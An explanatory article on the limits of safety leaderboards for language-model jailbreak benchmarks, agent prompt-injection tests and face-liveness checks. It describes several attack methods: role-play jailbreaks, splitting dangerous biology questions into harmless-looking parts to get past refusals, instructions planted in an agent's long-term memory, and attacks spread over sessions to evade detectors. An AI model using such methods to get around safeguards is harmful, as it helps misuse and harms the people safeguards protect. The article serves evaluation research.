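# Attacks that safety leaderboards cannot measure: biometric tests, content moderation and language-model benchmarks

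## What does a safeguard leaderboard measure, and what can it leave out?

A safeguard is a measure to stop people misusing a system. Banks that open accounts online run liveness checks, which judge whether a camera has recorded a living face or a picture of one. Social networks run moderation filters on users' posts. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. All of these safeguards sometimes fail, and anyone who relies on one wants to know how often. Part of the answer comes from leaderboards, which are public rankings of products or models by their score on one standardised test.

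Government agencies, industry groups and research organisations all run such tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-analysis software. MLCommons, an industry consortium, tests language models against jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce content it should refuse. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ranks leading models by their resistance to jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranking method. Rankings with similar names may measure different things. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) contrasts FAR.AI's ranking with one by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which grades companies on their safety practices and governance.

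Developers are among the first to read the scores, because NIST sends them a report card on each algorithm they submit. Buyers read them too, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. Rule-makers sometimes write a score into their rules. An earlier edition of the US digital identity guidelines recommended that a biometric system stop at least 90% of the test attacks of each relevant type, in a clause that a commenter quoted to NIST (2020). For the current edition, the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has turned the requirements into items that an assessor can check, as the trade site Biometric Update reported in *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* (2026).

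### One test from start to finish

Most standardised tests follow the same steps. The testers choose the targets, give each one a fixed set of attacks and usually some harmless inputs, record the outputs, score each output by a rule, and rank the targets by their total scores. The inputs, the recorded outputs and the scoring rule make up the harness, the fixed apparatus used to test every target.

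Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) document each of these steps in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They chose open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, as targets. They ranked the candidates by downloads over one month and allowed each developer at most one model in each of two size classes. Eight models completed the test.

The testers ran about 12,000 hazardous requests on twelve models. They kept requests that drew an unsafe answer from at least two models, and favoured those that most models handled safely. This filter makes sense because a jailbreak can only succeed where a model would otherwise respond safely, but it means the resulting percentages describe the chosen requests, not hazardous requests in general. Two reviewers then picked 24 requests for each of eleven kinds of harm, 264 in all. Every model received each request in plain words, as a baseline, and again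 in versions reworked with jailbreak techniques, for instance as a role-play.

The harness records one answer to one message, with no conversation before or after. An automated judge, itself built from language models, scores the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and from 0 to 2 on whether it gives practical help. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. The attack success rate follows directly:

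attack success rate = violating answers to attack prompts ÷ all scored answers to attack prompts

Across the eight models, 11.08% of answers to the plain requests were violations, compared with 18.65% under attack. Maple and colleagues grade each model by dividing its violation rate by that of a fixed reference model. A model is graded "Very Good" if its rate is half the reference rate or less, and "Poor" if it is three times the reference rate or more. The top grade, "Excellent", goes to any model with a violation rate of 0.1% or lower.

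Maple and colleagues found that the judge passed 16.4% of violating answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as violations. Those rates cannot both apply to the main run. A judge with those error rates would report at least 37.9% violations even for a model that never committed one, and the measured rate under attack was about half that. The published figures do not show what the judge's error rates were in the main run. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute percentages as precise and put more trust in the relative grades. Those grades are reliable to the extent that the judge errs about equally on every model, which they concede it may not.

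### Misses and false alarms

All 264 requests in the MLCommons benchmark are hazardous, so a model that refused every message would get a near-perfect score. Maple and colleagues recognise this and recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores. Tests of detection software usually deal with the problem by including harmless inputs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), NIST's test of liveness software, used about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 genuine faces. The genuine faces were used to measure the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that the safeguard wrongly flags.

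The two numbers pull against each other. Suppose that a liveness check gives every face a suspicion score between 0 and 100, and rejects any face that scores above a threshold. The testers show it 100 fakes and 1,000 real customers. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Threshold | Fakes accepted | Attack success rate | Real customers rejected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
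| 30 | 2 of 100 | 2% | 120 of 1,000 | 12% |
| 50 | 10 of 100 | 10% | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |
| 70 | 25 of 100 | 25% | 5 of 1,000 | 0.5% |

The software is the same in every row and only the threshold changes, so the vendor could truthfully advertise either an attack success rate of 2% or a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The harm each setting does depends on how common attacks are. If 1,000 out of a million people opening accounts are impostors, lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 stops 80 more impostors and turns away roughly 90,000 more real customers.

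A ranking by attack success rate means little unless the testers hold the false alarm rate constant, so Ngan and colleagues publish two rankings. One ranks products by the share of attacks they miss when allowed to wrongly flag 1% of genuine faces, which suits an automatic passport gate. The other ranks them by their false alarm rate when allowed to miss 1% of attacks, which suits access to a bank account. For two of the impersonation attacks in the 2023 test, a different product came first in each ranking.

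### Threat models, parts and wholes

Every test also depends on assumptions about the attacker. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can spend. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sorts such assumptions into goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the MLCommons benchmark, the attacker wants a harmful answer, cannot see the model's inner workings and may send only one message. An attack success rate is meaningful only in light of such assumptions, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns against comparing rates across threat models. A 20% success rate for an attacker who can send one message represents a different danger from the same rate for an attacker who can tamper with the model's training data.

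A threat class is a group of attacks that take the same route into a system. Holding a photograph up to a camera and wearing a silicone mask belong to one class because both put a false face in front of the lens. Feeding a recorded video into the phone's software belongs to another because it bypasses the camera.

How many of these routes a test can cover depends largely on what is being tested. A component-level evaluation tests one part of a safeguard on its own, such as a liveness algorithm or a bare language model. A system-level evaluation tests whether an attacker can reach a harmful end against the whole deployed product, by any permitted route. The two can give very different results. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by the strength of their mathematics. Then in 1993 the security researcher Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines, which ran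 on some of the largest cryptographic systems of the day. As Gaikwad recounts in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), almost all of the fraud came from faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment and the exploitation of human procedures, rather than from breaking the codes, which were strong enough that thieves had little reason to attack them.

A component test does not become a system-level evaluation when it is run on a finished product. Maple and colleagues note that their harness can test either a bare model or a product with extra filters around it. In both cases, the attacker can only send one text message.

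### Three reasons why an attack may be missing

A laboratory could rank door locks by clamping each one in a vice, trying to open it with hand picks for ten minutes, and recording whether it opens. The ranking would leave out many other ways into a house, for different reasons.

A safeguard leaderboard has a sampling gap when its test harness could represent an attack but nobody put that attack in the test set. Suppose a laboratory tests locks with forty kinds of pick, and a burglar has a different kind. The laboratory's vice, clock and scoring rule could all handle the new pick unchanged, so it can close the gap by buying one and adding it to the test.

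A burglar who breaks the window beside the door is a harder case, because the laboratory tests only a lock in a vice, with no door or window. Adding more picks would not help, since the test records only whether the lock opens, and breaking a window does not open it. This is structural exclusion, meaning that the harness cannot represent or score the attack, however many test cases the laboratory adds. To include it, the laboratory would have to build a wall with a door and a window, and change the scoring rule from "the lock opened" to "someone got inside".

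Drilling would work on a lock in a vice, and the technicians could time it, but the manufacturers lend their locks under a contract that forbids damaging them. In other tests, the obstacle may be a law, a safety rule or a website's terms of service. More equipment would not help in these cases, because somebody has to change the rule or get an exemption.

Adding test cases narrows the sampling gap but does nothing about the window or the drill. Even the sampling gap never closes permanently, because burglars invent new picks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that a defence's worth depends partly on how it performs against attacks that nobody has foreseen, which no fixed list can contain.

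The MLCommons benchmark leaves out attacks in three ways. It includes at least one technique from each of eight categories of jailbreak but doesn't cover every mechanism within them. It cannot represent attacks that unfold over several messages. It also omits closed commercial models, and therefore all attacks on them, partly because their terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing.

### When a narrow test becomes a problem

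A laboratory test helps a householder choose between two locks for the same door, partly because the test is narrow. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence needs a stated threat model because without one its claims are either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with unlimited powers could defeat any defence against deceptive inputs by altering the stored numbers that make up the AI model. They conclude that an attack from outside the stated threat model can be valuable research but does not count as breaking the defence. Narrow tests also have practical merits. NIST ran its liveness test on stored images, with no live camera and no users. Ngan and colleagues explain that this made the test uniform, repeatable and large, but left out some aspects of a working system.

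It also helps when testers state what their evaluations leave out. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published a guide to good evaluation practice that explicitly excludes adversarial testing of safeguards. Readers who see that exclusion can tell that a result obtained under the guide is not a judgment of safeguards.

A score can mislead when people take it to describe the whole system. Gaikwad compares this to early drug trials in the United States. From 1977 to 1993, the Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most of these trials. The trials could be sound for their mostly male participants, but doctors prescribed the drugs to women as well.

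Safety benchmarks can be misread in the same way. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 of them and finds that only 72, or 34%, specify the risks they leave out. It also criticises the habit of describing resistance to particular prompts as if it were safety in general. News coverage can broaden the claim slightly further. When NIST published its liveness results, Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* (2023) told businesses that the best software could give them confidence of catching most spoof attempts, "at least based on the latest laboratory testing". That qualification matters because the test included no attacks that bypass the camera.

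Bad scores generalize better than good ones. A lock that a technician can open in ten seconds with an ordinary pick is weak on any door, but a building whose lock resists every pick may still be insecure if there is a large window beside the door. Timm and colleagues apply this reasoning to their own minimum standard for language models. They write that a model that fails the standard lacks state-of-the-art security, but one that passes may still be insecure, because the standard leaves out some jailbreak methods, some kinds of harm, and every failure other than deliberate misuse.

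## Why does a standardised test shut out whole classes of attack?

A ranking is fair only if every product faces the same attacks under the same conditions, and repeatable only if another laboratory can run the test and get the same result. Designers meet these demands by fixing the inputs, choosing a small unit to score and starting every case afresh. These choices also exclude attacks that a real attacker could use.

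### What counts as one test case

Every test harness accepts inputs in a particular format, which lets testers give every product the same input. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark takes only text, so it cannot include a harmful request hidden in a picture, although many chatbots read pictures. Maple and colleagues write that image attacks would need different assumptions about the attacker's access and a different evaluation procedure. NIST tests with stored images, so there is no live camera for an attacker to bypass.

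The harness also scores one unit at a time, such as an image, a post or a reply. An attack escapes the test if each unit looks harmless and only the combination is harmful. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, cite the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had earlier asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A test that scores each reply separately would rightly pass an answer to that question.

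Brown and colleagues measured the effect with fifty multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology. Asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered correctly 1.3% of the time, because it refused nearly all of the questions. They then had a weaker model without safeguards break each question into harmless-looking parts, put the parts to GPT-5 separately and assemble an answer from the replies, which raised the success rate to 50.6%. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, but the weaker model on its own did little better than guessing.

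Testers have a good reason to stop after one reply. Two models will answer the same opening message differently, and a realistic attacker would then write a different second message to each, so the models would no longer be taking the same test.

Many harnesses also erase the product's memory between cases. Otherwise earlier cases could affect later ones, and two laboratories that ran the cases in a different order could get different results. Because of the reset, the test misses attacks that are planted in one case and take effect in a later one. The benchmark AgentDojo, for example, tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, against prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. Each of its 629 security test cases is confined to a single task. *Bad Memory* (2026) points out that AgentDojo offers no way to test an instruction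 that an agent saves to its long-term memory and obeys in a later session.

Some defences also ignore earlier sessions. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, built attacks that unfold over several sessions and tested them on a detector that checks each session alone. Its detection rate roughly halved on attacks rewritten to look innocent within any one session. The rate fell about as much for a detector that read the log of all the sessions at once, so keeping a record is not enough by itself. The study is small, with 54 scenarios in each set and detectors from a single model family.

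### Attacks that do not adapt

An adaptive attacker watches how a defence responds and changes the attack to suit. A fixed list of attacks doesn't adapt, but it gives every product the same test. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tried both approaches in a simulated nuclear control room. Five AI agents run the plant, and an attacker sends them messages over up to ten turns. The attack succeeds if the plant loses any of six critical safety functions.

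In one experiment, an attacking model wrote new messages for each team of agents. The plant lost a safety function in 23.7% of sessions when the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and in 37.5% when they ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. When Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded sessions word for word, the rates fell to 11.4% for GPT-5.4-mini and 8.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so GPT-5.4-mini now had the higher rate.

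Lee and colleagues used the replay because the result of a fresh attack depends on the attacker's luck as well as the model's robustness. Replaying recorded messages removes the luck, but the attacker can no longer respond to the model being tested. They also warn that the messages may suit the weaknesses of the model that originally received them. The reversal is weak evidence about which model is safer, because the experiments used different sets of sessions and the gap in the replay is only four sessions out of 149. Lee and colleagues state that a replay rate does not estimate how often a tailored attack would succeed.

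Developers may also train their models on a fixed list of attacks. Models that had learned to recognise those attacks would score better without being any safer, so MLCommons keeps its attacks secret. As a result, only authorised auditors and researchers can check which techniques are missing from the list.

### Boundaries, metrics and permission

Testers must also decide where the tested system ends. Lee and colleagues exclude physical access to the plant, use of an operator's real login, direct access to the control console and tampering with the simulator. Some of these exclusions protect the experiment, since an attacker who rewrote the simulator would reveal nothing about the agents. But an attacker with an operator's login could do serious damage at a real plant.

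A test's boundary can also make an untested attack look like a pass. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) discusses tools that search software for security holes and test each suspected hole in a sandbox, an isolated environment. If an attack needs a database that the sandbox cannot reach, the attempt fails, and the tool may record the software as clean. The paper lists this as a possible fault but does not trace it to a particular tool.

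The scoring rule determines which harms count. Lee and colleagues object that jailbreak benchmarks typically use another language model to judge whether text is harmful, and ignore physical consequences. Their own rule is also narrow, because it counts the complete loss of a plant's safety function but not its degradation. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusing harmful requests. By that measure, a model could get a perfect score and still give dangerous medical advice to someone who asked an innocent question.

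Sometimes the scoring method cannot handle an attack. MLCommons implemented twelve jailbreak techniques but reported results for only eleven. Because of a limitation in its automated judge, it left out the other, which relied on framing and deception.

Other attacks would fit the harness, but testers lack the access, money or legal right to run them. Closed models are missing from the MLCommons benchmark partly for this reason, and the law may forbid testers to hold the material that a moderation filter should catch. Manual red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, takes skilled staff, long planning and a lot of time. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), these demands have pushed testers towards automation. NIST says automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective but are particularly useful when time, expertise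 or resources are short.

Automation favours attacks that a program can generate and score. A test of an attack that is harder to automate can take a lot of work to build, even with a program's help. Brown and colleagues started with 4,800 machine-written questions to get their fifty on biology and some on cybersecurity.

### The arithmetic of unmeasured attacks

Suppose that a share *w* of real attack attempts would fit the harness, and that a fraction *f* of those succeed. The remaining share, 1 − *w*, takes other routes and succeeds at some unknown rate *g*. Then:

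overall success = *wf* + (1 − *w*)*g*

The test provides no information about *g*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Overall success therefore lies between *wf* and *wf* + (1 − *w*). With *w* = 0.6 and *f* = 1%, the lower limit is 0.6 × 1% = 0.6%, and the upper limit is 0.6% + 40% = 40.6%. Charles Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) gives this interval for any data in which some outcomes are missing, such as a survey that some people did not answer.

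More test cases make the estimate of *f* more precise but don't affect the rest. The table shows what happens if 1% of test attacks succeed and *w* stays at 0.6. The ranges for *f* are 95% confidence intervals.

| Test attacks | Successes | Range for *f* | Range for overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.1% to 43.3% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.5% to 40.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.98% to 1.02% | 0.6% to 40.6% |

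The range in the last column is at least 40 percentage points wide however large the test is, because the test leaves out 40% of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction between sampling variation, which confidence intervals describe, and validity, which is whether the test measures what people think it measures.

Quoting 1% as the product's overall failure rate assumes that unmeasured attacks succeed exactly as often as measured ones (*g* = *f*). Manski points out that the data cannot refute an assumption about outcomes that nobody observed. This assumption is also open to doubt, because attackers who can choose their method will tend to choose one that works.

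The test ranking may not match the ranking by overall attack success either. If 1% of test attacks succeed against product A and 5% against product B, then with *w* = 0.6 the tested routes add 2.4 percentage points less to A's overall attack success rate than to B's. A is still the worse product overall if the success rate of untested attacks is more than 6 percentage points higher against A than against B.

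In practice, *w* is also unknown, because a test harness does not record attacks that happen elsewhere. A survey researcher, by contrast, can count the people who did not answer. *w* may also fall over time if attackers move to unmeasured routes.

### Can automated search find a missing category?

Several studies have found that automated attack tools uncover more weaknesses on standard benchmarks than people do, and at lower cost. Gaikwad accepts that result but disputes the conclusion that human testers are becoming unnecessary. Every benchmark starts from a specification of the harms, attacks and settings to test. Automated tools search that space thoroughly, but Gaikwad argues that they cannot detect when the specification lacks a whole category. Gaikwad calls this problem the "threat-model coverage gap", the difference between the population the designers had in mind and the one that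 uses the product.

Test designers list the harms they know about, today mostly those that occur in English, under US and UK law and in Western institutions. A test built from that list rarely reveals harms outside it. Gaikwad argues that automation does not help, because searching an English-centred list more thoroughly will never show that the list is too English. Similarly, automated codebreaking improved for decades without producing side-channel attacks, which recover a secret key from how long a device takes to compute or how much current it draws. Those attacks came from researchers who knew about subjects that academic cryptographers had ruled out of scope.

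*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lends this some support. It sorts automated red-teaming methods by how they obtain their target. Some use an explicit description of the harm, some learn it from example data or a classifier's feedback, and some do both. In each case, the idea of what counts as harm comes from outside the search.

Gaikwad's argument is most convincing when the tool has a fixed scoring rule. It is less convincing when testers ask a language model to list what a benchmark has overlooked, because the model could easily suggest testing in Swahili. It is unclear whether the model would also list harms that only local people recognise.

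Gaikwad names three results that would count against the thesis:

- An automated attacker, confined to an English-centred list, finds harms specific to non-Western settings as often as evaluators native to those settings do.
- The harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread at random across languages and countries.
- Incident reporting absorbs non-English harms as quickly as English ones.

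Gaikwad's own experiment is a first test of whether the missed harms are spread at random. It used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and 100 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench. Software translated the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and another AI model labelled each reply safe or unsafe. Gaikwad dropped the 25 requests about copyrighted text because they measured ability instead of safety, since the model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent ones in Yoruba. The model gave no unsafe replies to the remaining 75 requests in English, but gave 35 unsafe replies to their 375 translated versions, a rate of 9.3%.

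The samples are small. A model with a true failure rate of 3% would pass all 75 prompts about one time in ten. Gaikwad calculates that if the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 770 experiments (*p* = 0.0013). But that calculation treats the 375 prompts as independent, when they are 75 requests translated five times. Twenty-five of the 75 requests account for 24 of the 35 unsafe replies.

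The labels are another weakness, because no native speaker checked them and the labelling model may make more mistakes in some languages than in others. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof and says it cannot separate the effects of poor translation, wrong labels and gaps in the model's training.

Missing languages are also a sampling gap, not a structural exclusion. Gaikwad's harness handled a Swahili prompt in the same way as an English one, because both are text. Designers can close this gap by adding prompts, if they have a judge that works in each language. Adding prompts does not help when the scoring rule does not cover a harm. If the judge has no category for a local form of incitement, it will mark the reply safe until the designers change the rule.

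### Does patching after release close the gap?

Developers may not need to foresee every attack if they can fix weaknesses as people find them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a strong version of this approach, in which a hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours against newly discovered jailbreaks. A criminal with a jailbreak that worked on every request might get only a few answers before an update blocked it.

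Gaikwad agrees that patching helps. Yong and colleagues measured a 79% jailbreak rate on GPT-4 in late 2023, and Gaikwad considers the much lower rate for Llama consistent with two more years of safety training in many languages. Because the models differ, however, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in rates is due to patching.

Patching only works if somebody notices the attack and reports it. Gaikwad doubts that this happens evenly, and studies of public incident databases support that doubt. Almost all reports in the AI Incident Database come from English-language media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that three countries account for 60% of the incidents in another database, AIAAIC. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies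 and organisations.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes reporting as a series of filters whose biases multiply. If English-language harms pass each of three filters half the time and other harms pass a quarter of the time, the former are eight times as likely to reach the database. Its example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to pursue a claim, no journalist reports the problem, and the operator eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern. Slow harms are also easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report.

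A company that runs its own chatbot does not have to rely on the news, because it can search its logs in any language. This weakens the argument from public databases, but logs are incomplete in other ways. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three NIST workshops and a literature review, cites research showing that developers often do not know how people use their models unless the businesses that deploy them pass the information on. Those businesses may be unable to do so, because activity logs can contain personal data that the law forbids them to share without consent. When people download an open-weight model and run it themselves, the developer may have no logs at all. Even when logs are available, an attack is hard to spot if it is spread over many requests that each look harmless.

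*AutoPI* (2026) points out that if a benchmark omits an attack technique, neither a weakness to that technique nor a fix for it affects the benchmark's average. A developer that spends its budget on defending against an omitted attack therefore gains nothing in the ranking. Patches based on too narrow a set of attacks can also make a model more vulnerable to others. *AutoPI* cites an experiment on prompt injection in which researchers trained a model against extra attacks that mostly followed two templates. The success rate of a family of attacks not used in the training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

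## What do face-liveness tests leave out, and what changed when the missing attack got its own test?

Testers can build a separate test for attacks that an existing test cannot represent, and they have done so for face liveness. NIST's 2023 test covered false faces shown to a camera but not attacks that bypass the camera. By 2026, several commercial laboratories were selling tests of these bypass attacks, and EU rules required some identity services to pass one. However, the newer tests do not produce an error rate, and they have exclusions of their own.

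### From the camera to the decision

A bank that opens accounts online must identify applicants without meeting them. Applicants typically photograph an identity document and film their own face with a phone or webcam. ANSSI and BSI, the French and German cybersecurity agencies, want the check to establish that the face is live and untampered, that the document is genuine and in the applicant's possession, and that the face matches the portrait in the document. Some services automate the whole check, while others have an operator review doubtful cases, review every case, or interview each applicant by video call.

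In all of these arrangements, the applicant controls the camera. The provider's server receives a stream of data, and the provider cannot see whether a camera recorded it.

Software then extracts measurements from the image, compares them with a stored reference, calculates a match score and accepts or rejects the applicant. The standard diagram of this chain marks nine points where an attacker could interfere. It goes back to 2001, when Nalini Ratha and colleagues at IBM mapped the attack paths. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs compares biometric spoof evaluations, urges attention to injection attacks* touches on this history.

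| Where the attacker interferes | What the attacker does | Test standard that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera (point 1) | Shows it a false face | ISO/IEC 30107 |
| Data leaving the camera (point 2) | Replaces the image | CEN/TS 18099 and the draft ISO/IEC 25456 |
| Signal processor | Overrides it | None of these |
| Extracted measurements | Alters them | None of these |
| Comparison software | Overrides it | None of these |
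| Match score | Alters it | None of these |
| Final decision | Overrides it | None of these |
| Database of references | Overrides or alters it | None of these |
| Reference taken from the database | Alters it | None of these |

The last column follows *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025), a slide deck that marks each standard's scope on the diagram. Kévin Carta edits the two newer standards and directs CLR Labs, a laboratory that sells such tests.

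An attack at the first point is a presentation attack, in which the attacker shows the sensor a false face, print, screen or mask. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), usually cited as ISO/IEC 30107-3, is the international standard for testing defences against it. The standard covers only attacks at the capture device and excludes "overall system-level security". An attack at the second point is an injection attack, in which the attacker bypasses the real camera and feeds false images into the data stream.

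### What NIST measured in 2023

NIST based its test on the ISO/IEC standard, so it tested only the first point. In January and February 2023 it accepted up to two algorithms per developer from anywhere in the world, and it received 82 from 45 developers. All of them were meant to detect impersonation, in which an attacker poses as somebody else, for instance to get into a bank account. Twenty-seven were also meant to detect evasion, in which people hide who they are, for instance to enter a casino unrecognised.

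The roughly 20,000 attack images fell into nine categories. NIST had planned to keep all nine secret so that developers could not tune their software to them. After seeing the results, Ngan and colleagues named the three that several developers could detect well: photographs on paper or on a screen, flexible silicone masks, and protective face masks. They published error rates for the other six but identified them only by number. Descriptions of all nine attacks were already public, so any developer could have prepared for them.

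The table shows the best results in the impersonation task, which used five of the nine categories. Different algorithms may account for different figures.

| Attack | Attack images | Lowest share of attacks missed, flagging 1% of genuine faces | Lowest share of genuine faces flagged, missing 1% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo on paper or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
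| Silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 20% |

These are the best of 82 entries, and Ngan and colleagues write that only a small percentage of the algorithms showed notable detection ability. If a product misses none of *n* independent attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For the zeros on the 207 mask images, that limit is 1.4%, and it would be higher if many of the images show the same few masks.

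In the ordinary photo attacks, the image usually showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. Zooming in removed both, and every algorithm did worse. In the evasion task, the lowest miss rate rose from 0.9% to 6%. Some of the software had probably learned to detect edges and hands, which a careful attacker would keep out of view. The gap was in the sample of images, and NIST closed it by adding the zoomed images to its existing test.

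The figures for type 4 matter most to a buyer because a bank has to choose one threshold for all the attacks it faces. The last column of the table instead uses a separate threshold for each attack. In the impersonation task, every algorithm that caught 99% of type 4 attacks also flagged at least 20% of genuine faces. A bank that needed to catch that many would have to accept that false alarm rate, even though the best software could stop photographs while flagging almost no genuine faces. In the evasion task, the best algorithm missed 62% of type 4 attacks while flagging 1% of genuine faces. Because NIST did not say what type 4 is, buyers cannot judge whether their customers' accounts are exposed to it.

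Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, and the total outperformed the best single algorithm on every impersonation attack. A ranking of single algorithms doesn't measure the benefit of combining them.

### Why more images would not have covered injection

Ngan and colleagues say the test did not evaluate injection attacks or two kinds of defence: special hardware, such as depth sensors and infrared lights, and live interaction, such as asking the user to blink or turn their head. The test could therefore make a product look safer than it is by omitting injection, or leave out its strongest protection. They recommend the results mainly for cases where an ordinary camera takes a picture and sends it elsewhere, such as a passport photo taken in a shop.

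NIST could not have covered injection by adding injected images to its collection. The simplest thing to inject is a genuine recording of the victim, which an attacker has stolen and left unaltered. The file is identical to one from an honest session, so software that receives nothing but the file must give both the same score. If it flags 1% of genuine faces, it will flag about 1% of stolen genuine faces too and let the other 99% through:

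attack success rate = 1 − false alarm rate

Better software would not change this. Any evidence of the attack lies in how the image arrived, such as which device produced it or whether the person obeyed an instruction the server had just sent. NIST's harness held stored images and recorded none of that information.

An attacker may also inject an altered or synthetic face, and a collection of images can test whether software recognises the alteration. *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (Ma, 2025) describes a competition of this kind. Its dataset has 18,250 real videos and 679,097 forged ones, covering 14 physical and 40 digital kinds of attack on each of 2,875 participants. Of the 137 teams that entered, 12 reached the final. A high score in such a competition is evidence that a product can spot a forged face, but not that it can detect an unaltered recording.

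### The objections in 2022

NIST published its plan for comment in spring 2022. Biometric Update's *NIST plans new biometrics test for presentation attack detection systems* reported that injection and special hardware would be out of scope. FaceTec, which sells liveness software, objected on the last day of the comment period.

FaceTec's *NIST FRVT-PAD Commentary* (2022) argues that liveness detection alone cannot stop injection. FaceTec says the provider also needs software on the user's device to check that the images come from a working camera in real time, and that a test without this step would only "build over-confidence" in the products that did well. The company also objects that testing with stored images excludes products that guide the user's movements, such as its own software, which asks users to move closer to the camera, and Apple's Face ID, which asks them to roll their head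 when they enrol.

The company had a commercial interest in asking for a test that would suit its product. It was still right about what the existing test excluded, and the published NIST report plainly states the same exclusions. Ngan and colleagues also note that software on personal devices may struggle to tell a virtual camera from a physical one.

NIST would have struggled to adopt two of FaceTec's other proposals and keep the test. FaceTec wanted products to return only "proven" or "not proven", because an attacker who can see a score can improve a fake step by step. But NIST needs scores so that it can hold the false alarm rate constant. FaceTec also wanted NIST to invite outside hackers to attack the products, as FaceTec did with a $200,000 reward. The company reported that its software had withstood more than 110,000 attacks in 28 months. That number is hard to interpret without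 knowing how skilled the attackers were, and a contest would not rank products fairly if each one faced different hackers.

NIST did not change the scope of its test. It noted in its plan that the Department of Homeland Security intended to test hardware, and the department later ran the RIVR tests of remote identity products. As of December 2026, NIST appears not to have published a second round, so its results cover software that developers submitted almost four years ago.

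### Building a test for the second attack point

By then France already had a scheme that covered injection. ANSSI introduced PVID in 2021 to certify remote identity services, and Carta describes it as the first certification scheme of its kind from a national agency. Testers must try presentation attacks, injection attacks and forged documents against each service. In 2023 CLR Labs compared the main testing schemes and, according to Biometric Update, only PVID and CLR Labs' own service tested injection. CLR Labs had an interest in pointing this out. The schemes that didn't test it included those of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication, and of international payment networks. By mid-2024 PVID had certified five products, according to a talk by Carta reported in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*.

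Laboratories elsewhere could write their own test plans, so results from two of them might be hard to compare. European experts had begun work on a shared method in September 2021, encouraged by vendors' claims that fraudsters were turning to injection. CEN, the European standards committee, published the method in November 2024 as *Biometric data injection attack detection*, or CEN/TS 18099. It is a provisional specification, initially valid for three years. After two years, CEN asks its members whether it can become a full European standard.

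The Slovenian (SIST, 2025) and German (DIN, 2025) editions reproduce the 2024 text under a new date. Laboratories and vendors sometimes cite a 2025 edition, which can be mistaken for a revision.

An international version is taking longer. ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024) proposed a standard on the same subject, with a near-final draft due by January 2026 and publication planned for July 2027. In June 2026, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* was still a working draft, so publication may be delayed.

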